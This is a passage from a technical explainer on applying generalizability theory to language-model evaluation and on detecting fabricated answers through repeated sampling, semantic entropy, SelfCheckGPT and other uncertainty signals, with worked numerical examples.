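Using many wordings helps less when the wording component is small. If the components were 0.01 for wording and 0.24 for draws, the standard error would be 0.13 with one wording, 0.11 with three and 0.09 with thirty. For question 2, where the wording component was estimated at zero, the standard error is 0.09 in every design.

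Wordings also cost more than draws, because someone has to write and check them. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the D-study as a search for the best design within a budget. For a single question, the best number of draws per wording is

R = √(draw component / wording component × cost of a wording / cost of a draw)

If a wording costs as much as 100 draws, this gives about eight draws per wording for question 1 and about 49 for a question with components of 0.01 and 0.24.

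An overall score, such as a model's accuracy on N questions, has more sources of error, because other questions would have served as well:

error variance = question / N + wording / V + question × wording / (N × V) + draw / (N × V × R)

The four-question example had components of 0.097, 0.023, 0.026 and 0.137, in that order. With 100 such questions, one wording and one draw, the standard error is 0.16. Increasing the number of questions to 300 reduces it only to 0.15, while asking the original 100 in three wordings takes the same number of calls and reduces it to 0.10. The general effect of wording is unusually large in that example. It was tiny in Messing's MMLU data, so adding new questions was the better use of calls until there were none left to add.

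### Ranking questions and applying a cut-off

Both of the usual coefficients give the share of variance that reflects real differences between the objects of measurement, but they count different things as error. For questions that all appear in the same wordings:

- **Relative error** = question × wording / V + draw / (V × R)
- **Absolute error** = relative error + wording / V
- **Generalizability coefficient** = question / (question + relative error)
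- **Dependability coefficient** = question / (question + absolute error)

The generalizability coefficient suits ranking. If an investigator wants to check the fifty lowest-scoring questions by hand, a wording that lowers every question's score by 0.2 doesn't matter, because the order stays the same. The dependability coefficient suits a cut-off. If the investigator instead checks every question that the model gets right less than half the time, that wording can lower a question's score from 0.6 to 0.4, so the question is wrongly flagged. Messing gives the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as an example of ranking and AILuminate's safety grades as an example of a cut-off.

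The components of the four-question example give these values:

| Design | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 draw | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1 wording, 30 draws | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 wordings, 10 draws each | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 30 wordings, 1 draw each | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When wordings are written separately for each question, the two coefficients are equal because no wording is common to all the questions, so every effect of wording can change how the questions rank.

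The number of draws needed for a good coefficient depends on how much the answers differ between questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed studies that counted the brands in models' recommendations. With five runs of each question, the generalizability coefficient was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts. The number of brands varied widely across the 250 questions, so a few runs were enough to tell them apart, but it varied much less across the five versions.

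Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the protocol, recommended fixed numbers of runs in an earlier version of the paper. Those numbers turned out to rest on synthetic data, and the corrected version replaces them with a rule. The number of runs needed for a coefficient of 0.80 is four times the variance between runs, divided by the variance between questions. (The multiplier is 0.80 / 0.20, so a target of 0.90 needs nine.) For the Valentine's question, the interval implies at least 19 runs, and at its lower end no number of runs would be enough.

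### Adding other models

Kishore's tutorial works through a design whose facets are prompts, models and runs, and whose objects of measurement are texts rather than questions. In the example, learners of English write 120 requests for a deadline extension. Three models rate each text from 0 to 5, using four versions of the scoring instructions and five runs of each combination. These are the simulated ratings mentioned earlier, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real model.

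The estimated components that affect the ranking of texts are:

| Source | Component |
|---|---|
| Text | 1.089 |
| Text × model | 0.154 |
| Run | 0.108 |
| Text × prompt × model | 0.072 |
| Text × prompt | 0.052 |

These components explain why the same ratings gave both the 0.93 and the 0.74 reported earlier. Within one configuration (one prompt on one model), the three interactions are the same in every run, so they look like real differences between texts, and the coefficient is (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.052) / 1.475 = 0.93. When generalizing to other prompts and models, the interactions count as error, and the coefficient for a single rating is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

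The D-study then compares ways to improve on that single rating:

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per text | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Running one configuration five times raises the coefficient only to 0.78, and even unlimited runs would leave it just below 0.80. Running two prompts once on each of two models takes four calls and gives a coefficient of 0.88. The design in the last row takes five times as many calls as the one above it and raises the coefficient by 0.01.

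Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After Messing allowed for variation across tasks and harnesses (the software that runs the agent), none of the 16 pairs remained separate. On Chatbot Arena, averaging 1-to-5 ratings over five prompts and three judges raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges compared two replies directly, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points.

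### This model only, or any capable model?

Whether to include other models in the calculation depends on the claim. A facet is fixed if the investigator wants to draw conclusions only about the conditions used, and random if those conditions represent a larger set. A company checking the one model it has deployed should therefore treat the model as fixed, while someone asking which questions are hard for capable models in general should treat models as random.

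Fixing a facet raises the coefficient because it moves variance from error to signal. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, illustrates this with two raters who scored 419 pupils' texts on eight scales, such as spelling and organization. A pupil's particular strength in spelling is a real part of the score if every future assessment will use the same eight scales, but it is partly luck in the choice of scales if another set would have been acceptable.

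Kishore's components give three coefficients for the same single rating, depending on the claim:

| The score should hold for | Random facets | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt on this model | Runs | 0.93 |
| Any acceptable prompt on this model | Runs, prompts | 0.84 |
| Any acceptable prompt on any capable model | Runs, prompts, models | 0.74 |

The ratings are equally consistent in all three rows, which differ only in how broad a claim they support. Kishore reports that fixing the models raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 for the design with four prompts, three models and one run. The higher figure is legitimate if the report covers only those three models' judgments. At least one facet has to be random, since otherwise there would be nothing to generalize over.

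Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its seven AI raters as a sample from a larger universe of raters. Messing treats models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. Treating them as fixed seems the safer default, because nobody draws models at random, and the available ones come from a few companies and share much of their training data. Adding models also can't remove a bias they all share, and that bias counts as signal in every row of the table.

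### Why a few wordings give a poor estimate

A D-study relies on variance components that may be estimated from only three or four wordings or models. In question 1, the three wordings gave A in 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of draws. An investigator with only the first two wordings would have estimated the wording component at zero, and might then have used all thirty calls on one wording.

A variance estimated from three levels depends on how far apart those three happen to fall. If the effects follow a normal distribution, and there are enough draws to ignore their noise, the 95% interval for the true variance is:

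| Wordings or models | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 40 × estimate |
| 4 | 0.32 × estimate | 14 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |
| 30 | 0.63 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |

More draws don't narrow these intervals. In Kishore's example, 7,200 ratings give the run component a narrow interval, from 0.104 to 0.112, but the component for differences in the models' general severity has an interval from 0.020 to 4.136 because there are only three models. In standard deviations, that is 0.14 to 2.0 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked wordings and treating models as fixed when more aren't available.

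The uncertainty should carry through to the coefficients. Hardy and Kim do this by drawing many plausible sets of components from a Bayesian model and computing both coefficients for each set, which gives an interval for each. A simpler check is to repeat the D-study with the wording component at each end of its interval. For question 1 the lower end was 0.04, which gives standard errors of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.07 for one, three and thirty wordings. Spreading the calls across wordings is still the best choice, though by a smaller margin.

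Choosing which facet to expand is often easier than predicting the exact error. In Messing's simulations, using a D-study to choose between more prompts and more repeats gave the right answer over 90% of the time when one source of error clearly dominated. It did little better than chance when the two options were almost equally good, but a wrong choice then matters very little. Variance components from one simulated model gave poor predictions for another. Applying a low-noise model's components to a noisier one gave errors of 55% to 59% in the predicted variance, and the reverse gave errors of 127% to 154%. Even so, the recommended change was wrong in only 9% to 13% of cases. A new model therefore needs a new pilot if the predicted precision matters.

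### Answers that the draws miss

The formulas so far describe the precision of an average. Someone looking for fabrications also wants to know whether the model ever gives a different answer. If an alternative has probability p in each draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Probability of the alternative | Missed by 5 draws | Missed by 10 draws | Draws needed for a miss below 0.05 |
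|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 299 |

Five draws will usually miss an answer that the model gives 10% of the time, and ten draws will miss it about a third of the time.

Even when every draw matches, the model could still sometimes give other answers. A model that gives its main answer 74% of the time will give it ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). After ten matching draws, the other answers could therefore still have a combined probability of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty matching draws lower that limit to about 10%.

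These figures apply only to the wording used. Suppose that one acceptable wording in ten always produces G12D and the rest always produce G12C. Ten draws of one randomly chosen wording then miss G12D with probability 0.90, two draws of each of five wordings with probability 0.59, and one draw of each of ten wordings with probability 0.35. When an alternative answer depends entirely on phrasing, adding wordings makes it more likely to appear, but adding draws of the same wordings does not.

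Questions with several possible answers are harder still. McCabe and colleagues consider a model where the second most common meaning among its answers is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. With five possible meanings, ten draws miss one of them on average. Corrections for unseen meanings can help, and *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) finds that its own correction helps most when draws are fewest. But these corrections estimate how much is missing and can't recover the missing answers.

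Ten draws per question, a common choice in published work, are thus enough to find large splits but not rare alternatives. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports a pilot in which estimates of models' behaviour settled after about 20 draws per question, and uses 30 to be safe. When Żatuchin simulated comparisons between two conditions on a single question, five draws detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 draws.

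### From pilot to final design

1. Write down the claim. Decide whether it concerns one model or any capable model, whether the scores will rank questions or face a cut-off, how large a standard error is acceptable, and how rare an alternative answer would matter.
2. Run a pilot with the model and settings of the final study. Messing's 30 questions and five draws are a reasonable start, but use six to ten wordings if possible.
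3. Read a sample of the answers before estimating anything. In Messing's MMLU study, one wording lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Scoring them as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%, and a D-study would have recommended buying more prompts to fix a formatting mistake.
4. Estimate the components and calculate the error for several designs with the same number of calls. Repeat the calculation at both ends of the interval for the wording component, and prefer a design that is acceptable at both.
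5. Check that design against the table of missed answers. For question 1, ten wordings with three draws each give a standard error of 0.15. They have a 96% chance of catching a 10% alternative that depends on the draw, but only a 65% chance if it depends entirely on the wording.
6. Collect the final data in fresh draws and estimate the components again. Report them with their intervals, along with the wordings, the number of draws, the coefficient and the facets treated as fixed.

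## Using repeated answers to detect fabrication

A language model that lacks a fact still computes a probability for every possible next token, and unless it declines to answer, it produces something that fits the question. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the consequence with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" may get a high probability, because the training text probably mentions Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, so repeated draws will name different ones. Every check in this section relies on the premise that what a model has learned stays the same from draw to draw while what it fills in varies.

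Using repeated answers to detect fabrication assumes that a guessing model has several plausible answers to choose from and that none of them dominates. If a model guesses evenly among k answers, three draws all match with probability 1/k². That is 25% for a yes-or-no question and about 1 in 133,000 for a birthday, so open questions with many possible answers expose guessing much better than questions with two or four options. But if one answer has 80% of the probability, even five draws will all match about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The method also assumes that the question has only one good answer, since otherwise a well-informed model may vary its answers too.

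### Asking who wrote a cited work

Invented references were an early test case, because it is easy to find out whether a title exists. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, checked them as follows:

1. Ask a model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, which gives 1,000 titles.
2. Ask the same model who wrote each title, three times in separate sessions.
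3. Have the model rate the overlap between pairs of author lists from 0 to 100%, and average the ratings. A reply that isn't a list of authors counts as no overlap.
4. Treat titles with low overlap as invented.

The second step asks for a new detail because repeating the original request would be uninformative, since a model could list five different real titles each time. The idea comes from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with asking the model directly, ten times, whether the title exists and counting the "yes" answers.

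A web search for each exact title was used to determine whether it existed. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. Based on the searches, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 73.6% of GPT-3's were invented.

For GPT-4, the author question separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878, about the same as the best direct question (0.887). The author question did better than the direct questions for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and averaging the two approaches gave the best result for every model. None of the checks was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

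The check failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. This broke the check's assumption that no single made-up answer dominates. The check also made the opposite mistake, treating a real title as invented when a model recalled the title but not its authors.

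Agrawal and colleagues described their methods as "impractically expensive" in 2023 (the whole study cost $412) and noted that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. An index is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to check references. Where no index exists, the author question is still a useful example of how to ask for a specific detail that would be the same every time if the thing were real.

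### Comparing each sentence with fresh samples

SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, handles longer text. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, at temperature zero. They then drew 20 more articles from each prompt at temperature 1, and scored every sentence of the first article by how well it agreed with the other 20. They tried five ways of comparing them:

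| Method | How it checks a sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 |
| NLI | Estimates the probability that each sample contradicts it | 92.5 |
| Word counts | Finds the word in it that is rarest in the samples | 85.6 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about it and answers them from each sample | 84.3 |
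| BERTScore | Measures its similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 |
| *For comparison:* token probability | Finds the token to which GPT-3 gave the lowest probability | 87.5 |
| *For comparison:* random guessing | | 73.0 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, as a percentage. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores 73 because human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false, so a score of 93 is only 20 points better than guessing.

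A harder test was finding the wholly false sentences in articles that were not false throughout. Guessing scored 30, the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities 39, and the prompt method 53. This test is the better guide to current models, because they rarely write an article in which three quarters of the sentences contain an error. Manakul and colleagues also compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the samples. That made almost no difference on the easier test (93.6) but raised the score on the harder one to 65. Fresh samples are a poorer substitute for a reference text when a few false sentences are mixed with true ones.

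The two best methods treat omissions differently. If an article mentions a person's first job and most of the samples leave it out, the prompt method counts the sentence as unsupported, even if it is true. The NLI method scores only contradiction and support, so it is less likely to penalise a detail just because few samples mention it.

The prompt method needs one call for each pair of sentence and sample, or 38,160 calls for this study. Using four samples instead of 20 cut the number of calls to a fifth and lowered the correlation between article scores and human judgement only from 0.78 to 0.76. Manakul and colleagues suggest NLI as the more practical choice. They also point out that one sentence can mix true and false statements, which is why later methods split text into single claims.

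### Semantic entropy as a detector

Farquhar and colleagues published their test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in June 2024. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed the entropy from those. They used a separate answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, as the model's actual answer and treated it as suspect when the entropy was high.

One question in the study was about the function of the protein STARD10. The model answered that it inhibits a cell-growth pathway. When sampled again, the model variously linked it to the cell's internal skeleton, gene recombination, and the breakdown of fats. The reference answer is that it transports lipids. Each of the model's answers is fluent and specific, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

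The study covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers over the 30 combinations:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with its other draws shown | 0.698 |
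| Entropy of the exact wording, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning, so that paraphrases don't count as disagreement, raised the AUROC by 0.10.

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets confabulations, not consistent errors, and they state that low entropy does not guarantee a true answer. The test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. That is reasonable, but users mostly want to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason, and 0.790 is the relevant figure for that purpose.

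The ranking may also depend on the models, which all date from 2023. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better in larger models, and Farquhar and colleagues expected this method might become more competitive as models improved.

### Later tests of instability

By 2026, researchers were asking how much of this procedure is necessary. In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) dropped the comparison of meanings. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 130 questions each and sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.7. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice exams, and instructions with a checkable format, so software could extract a final answer and compare it exactly.

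| | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five draws agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Flagging every disagreement would catch 60% of the errors (61 of 101) and wrongly flag 9% of the correct answers (38 of 419). The other 40 wrong answers were repeated in all five draws. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o figure is imprecise because the model made few errors.

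The paper reports that this simple measure does as well as semantic entropy. That result is almost guaranteed, because the paper's version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, as Arana and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the simple measure would do as well on open-ended questions.

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) wrote ten paraphrases of each question instead of sampling answers to the same wording repeatedly. They took one greedy answer to each paraphrase and computed the modal share, the percentage of answers that matched the most common one. The modal share averaged 23.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and rose to 55.9% after they removed 32% of the model's parameters.

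The title is true by definition, because the paper uses "hallucination" only for answers that change under rewording and calls stable falsehoods "incorrectness". The distinction matters because a model can become both more stable and more wrong. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave a mixture of answers including Jupiter, while the compressed model answered "the sun" in six of ten wordings. Flouro and Chadwick are promoting their own compression method, for which a patent is pending, and in a second test the same compression lowered stability on factual questions from 0.44 to 0.23. They didn't measure how well stability under rewording predicts errors. The better reason to include several wordings in a check, as the previous section explained, is that draws of a single wording can't reveal an answer that depends on phrasing.

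### Cheaper signals from a single answer

Repeated draws multiply the cost of every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the increase at five to ten times. Several other signals need only one answer:

- **Token probabilities** show how likely the model's own tokens were. They cost almost nothing, but some services hide them.
- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model gives when asked how sure it is. It costs a few tokens and works with any service.
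- **Self-evaluation** asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "False". It needs a second short call and access to probabilities.
- **Probes** are small classifiers that predict errors from hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They are cheap to run but need access to the model's internals and a set of training examples.

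Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on the same answers from 17 datasets, using five draws for the methods that need them. These are the average AUROCs on their eight question-answering sets:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
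| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Token probabilities worked better than both methods based on repeated draws for all four models, and took a fraction of the computation. The trained probe was best or tied for best among these six methods. Outside question answering, the ranking changed from task to task, and no family of detectors was best on every task.

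Li and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers from the same dataset they tested it on, an advantage it would often lack in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier became less accurate when the new questions differed from its training questions. Kossen and colleagues reduced this problem by training a probe to predict semantic entropy, which requires no answer key, instead of correctness. Their probe transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, and it can work before the model writes any tokens, but it was less accurate than taking the ten draws.

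Semantic entropy did far worse here than in the *Nature* study. Li and colleagues used half as many draws, different models, and many questions that supplied answer options or a passage to read, where missing facts cause fewer of the errors. The results for individual datasets fit that explanation. On trivia questions, SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Qwen3 8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it scored 0.67 for both. Repeated draws are a good way to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but they work much less well for finding falsehoods it has learned.

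Even the low scores may be too high. None of the roughly 500 results in the main comparison is below 0.50, although a useless detector should fall below it about half the time. Perhaps the software reversed any score that pointed the wrong way, which a user without an answer key couldn't do. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) did find detectors that pointed the wrong way. It tested six on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three of them, including semantic entropy, tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A simpler measure of agreement between five draws pointed the right way and reached 0.638, while self-evaluation reached 0.688.

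The signals can also complement each other. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. Agreement over ten draws was almost useless for finding the errors among them, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models. The entropy of the token probabilities reached 0.686 and 0.732 on the same answers, because it reflects the small probabilities of other tokens even when sampling rarely picks them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence from the same set of draws, so using the token probabilities requires no extra sampling. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 measurements, including stability under paraphrase, and had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone.

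The choice of signal therefore depends mostly on the user's access to the model. If a hosted model returns only text, repeated draws are usually better than stated confidence, and worth the extra queries for answers that matter. If the service also returns token probabilities, it makes sense to try those first and add repeated draws if doing so improves results on a set of test questions. A probe is worth building for someone who runs the model, has labelled answers, and expects future questions to resemble the ones already labelled.

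### Setting a threshold

A detector gives each answer a score, and someone has to decide which scores are bad enough to act on. A threshold from a published study is a poor guide, because scores depend on the model, the temperature, the number of draws and the method of comparing answers. It is better to run the check on three sets of questions whose status is already known:

- **Familiar questions**, which the model should be able to answer. These show how often the check raises a false alarm.
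- **Obscure questions** with verified answers, from the area where people will use the model. It will know some and not others.
- **Questions about invented people or works**, where any specific answer is a fabrication. These show how much the check catches.

A search for each invented item's exact name or title should confirm that nothing real matches it. Some items should resemble nothing in particular, while others should closely resemble real ones, because those are the most likely to get the same false answer every time, as the operations research book did. Refusing to answer is the correct response to questions about invented items.

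Suppose an investigator collects ten draws for 100 questions of each kind, leaving out those the model refused, and sorts the questions by the size of the largest group of matching answers. The counts here are made up:

| Matching draws out of ten | Familiar | Obscure | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 45 | 10 |
| 8 or 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 to 7 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 or fewer | 1 | 20 | 45 |

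Flagging every question with fewer than ten matching draws would catch 90% of the fabrications about invented items, but it would also flag 10% of the familiar questions. Flagging only those with fewer than eight would lower these rates to 75% and 4%. The choice depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does and how much work a false flag creates. The stricter rule is fine if a flag only triggers an automatic web search, but the looser rule may be better if a specialist needs an hour to check each flag.

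The familiar and invented sets are extremes, so they make the check look better than it will be in use. The obscure set gives more realistic rates. Suppose the rule of eight flags 40 of 100 obscure questions, and the answer key shows that 32 of the flagged answers and 13 of the other 60 are wrong. The check then catches 71% of real errors (32 of 45) and flags 15% of correct answers (8 of 55). If these rates are much worse than those from the other two sets, the investigator should plan with the obscure set's rates.

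Even with 100 questions per set, a catch rate of 75% has a 95% interval from about 66% to 82%. The investigator should test the chosen threshold on new questions, since picking the best of several thresholds on one set makes it look slightly better than it is.

The number of draws limits which entropy thresholds can give different results. Arana and colleagues used five draws per question, which can split in only seven ways. The smallest disagreement, four against one, has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so no question could score between 0 and 0.50. This is why they found the same results at every threshold from 0 to 0.5, with 81.0% of questions passing and 90.5% of those answered correctly. They take the matching results to mean that the threshold needs no careful tuning, but at 0.6 the four-to-one splits also passed and accuracy fell to 84.2%. The published percentages imply that the majority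 answer was right in only about 32 of the 69 questions with a four-to-one split.

Kossen and colleagues' method can divide scores into high and low without labelled questions. It tries each possible cut and keeps the one that leaves the scores on each side closest to that side's average. With entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the cut falls between 0.3 and 1.5. The cut is convenient for training a probe but has no fixed connection to the error rate. The method would divide the questions in two even if the model had answered them all correctly.

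### How many flagged answers are wrong

The catch rate and the false alarm rate don't determine how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the wrong ones repeat identically in every draw. A check flags 80% of the errors that vary, none of those that repeat, and 10% of the correct answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
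|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, varying | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong, repeated | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 130 flagged answers (31%) are wrong. Of the 870 that pass, 60 (7%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers before the check. The check finds 80% of the errors that vary, but only 40% of all errors, because half of them never vary. Its AUROC is 0.65, the average of the 40% of errors flagged and the 90% of correct answers passed. This is typical of the results for repeated draws in Li and colleagues' comparison.

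The same check has a very different meaning where errors are rarer or more common:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 106 | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 130 | 31% | 7% |
| 300 | 190 | 63% | 22% |

An answer that passes the check in the last row is more likely to be wrong than one that is flagged in the first row. Differences of this size are realistic. Cherif found that error rates varied 37-fold between three subject areas. A label such as "high confidence" is therefore misleading if it uses the same threshold for every subject. Estimating the error rate among passed answers in each subject, by checking a random sample, would be more informative.

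The check still helps a reviewer decide which answers to examine. In the example with 100 errors, reviewing the 130 flagged answers would find 40 of the errors, while reviewing 130 answers at random would find about 13. Lowering the threshold could catch at most ten more. The other 50 errors are the same in every draw, so the reviewer would have to find them by comparing answers with an outside source.

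## When an unstable answer does not mean ignorance

In the example with 100 errors, 90 of the 130 flagged answers were correct. A model can vary its answers for several reasons besides ignorance, and each calls for a different remedy. Political scientists have long debated a similar problem, because people also change their answers when interviewers repeat a question.

### The dispute over unstable opinions

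Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers put the same policy questions to the same group of Americans three times. Many respondents switched sides between interviews. Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many of them had no opinion on these questions and were in effect answering at random. Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that most people did have real opinions, and that vague questions added error to their answers.

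*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposed a third explanation. In its model, most people have conflicting thoughts about most political issues and answer based on whichever thoughts come to mind at the time. Someone who wants both better schools and lower taxes might support a spending bill in one interview and oppose it in the next.

A simplified yes-or-no version shows why repeated interviews alone could hardly settle the dispute. Suppose 68% of respondents give the same answer in two interviews. Any of these could be the reason:

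- **No opinion:** 36% of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin.
- **Vague question:** everyone has a fixed opinion, but the answer misstates it 20% of the time.
- **Mixed considerations:** everyone leans one way to some degree, and the leanings are spread almost evenly from "always no" to "always yes".

The share of people who give the same answer every time is then:

| | 2 interviews | 3 interviews | 10 interviews |
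|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| Vague question | 68% | 52% | 11% |
| Mixed considerations | 68% | 52% | 21% |

The explanations predict different results only from the fourth interview onward. People would remember their answers long before the tenth, but it is easy to draw ten fresh answers from a model. Over a set of yes-or-no questions, if the "no opinion" explanation is right, some questions would get ten matching answers and others would split about evenly. Under the "vague question" explanation, nearly every question would split around eight to two, and under "mixed considerations" the questions would show the full range of splits.

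The explanations also make different predictions about what would steady the answers:

| Explanation | Who gives unstable answers | What would steady them | Equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | People who have not thought about the issue | Forming an opinion | It lacks the fact and guesses |
| Vague question | Nearly everyone, if the question is vague enough | A clearer question | It has the fact, but the question is unclear |
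| Mixed considerations | People with conflicting thoughts | A question that always brings the same thoughts to mind | It has several relevant associations, and the prompt or an early token decides which one it uses |

Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, tested the last of these predictions with questions that framed an issue in terms of particular considerations. Changing the frame changed the pattern of support on two of four issues, but adding a frame made answers only modestly more stable. Factual questions are easier to study than opinions because an investigator can look up the right answer and see which changes to the question help.

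### Several correct answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two questions about diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so a model that names different hormones in different draws must sometimes be wrong. Type 2 diabetes has several suitable medications, including metformin and the sulfonylureas, so a model could name a different one in each draw and always be right.

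They express the difference as a sum. Let p* be the true distribution of valid answers and p the model's distribution:

total uncertainty = entropy of p* + divergence of p from p*

The entropy of p* measures the variation in answers that comes from the question itself, often called aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, measures the model's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty.

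If only one answer is valid, the entropy of p* is zero and ignorance equals −ln(probability of the correct answer). High entropy in the model's answers then implies some ignorance. For example, the 70/30 split between G12C and G12D has an entropy of 0.61 nats. With two possible answers, this entropy means that neither has a probability above 0.7, so ignorance is at least −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 nats. A model with low entropy may still be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove only that this is unlikely for a model that is accurate on average and often confident.

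The guarantee fails when several answers are valid. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. If the question asks for one component of the fire triangle, those answers could be heat, fuel and oxygen. The probabilities then almost exactly match the true distribution as estimated by Tomov and colleagues, and the ignorance is zero. If only the third answer is correct, the ignorance is −ln 0.29 = 1.24. The draws look the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the draws can distinguish them.

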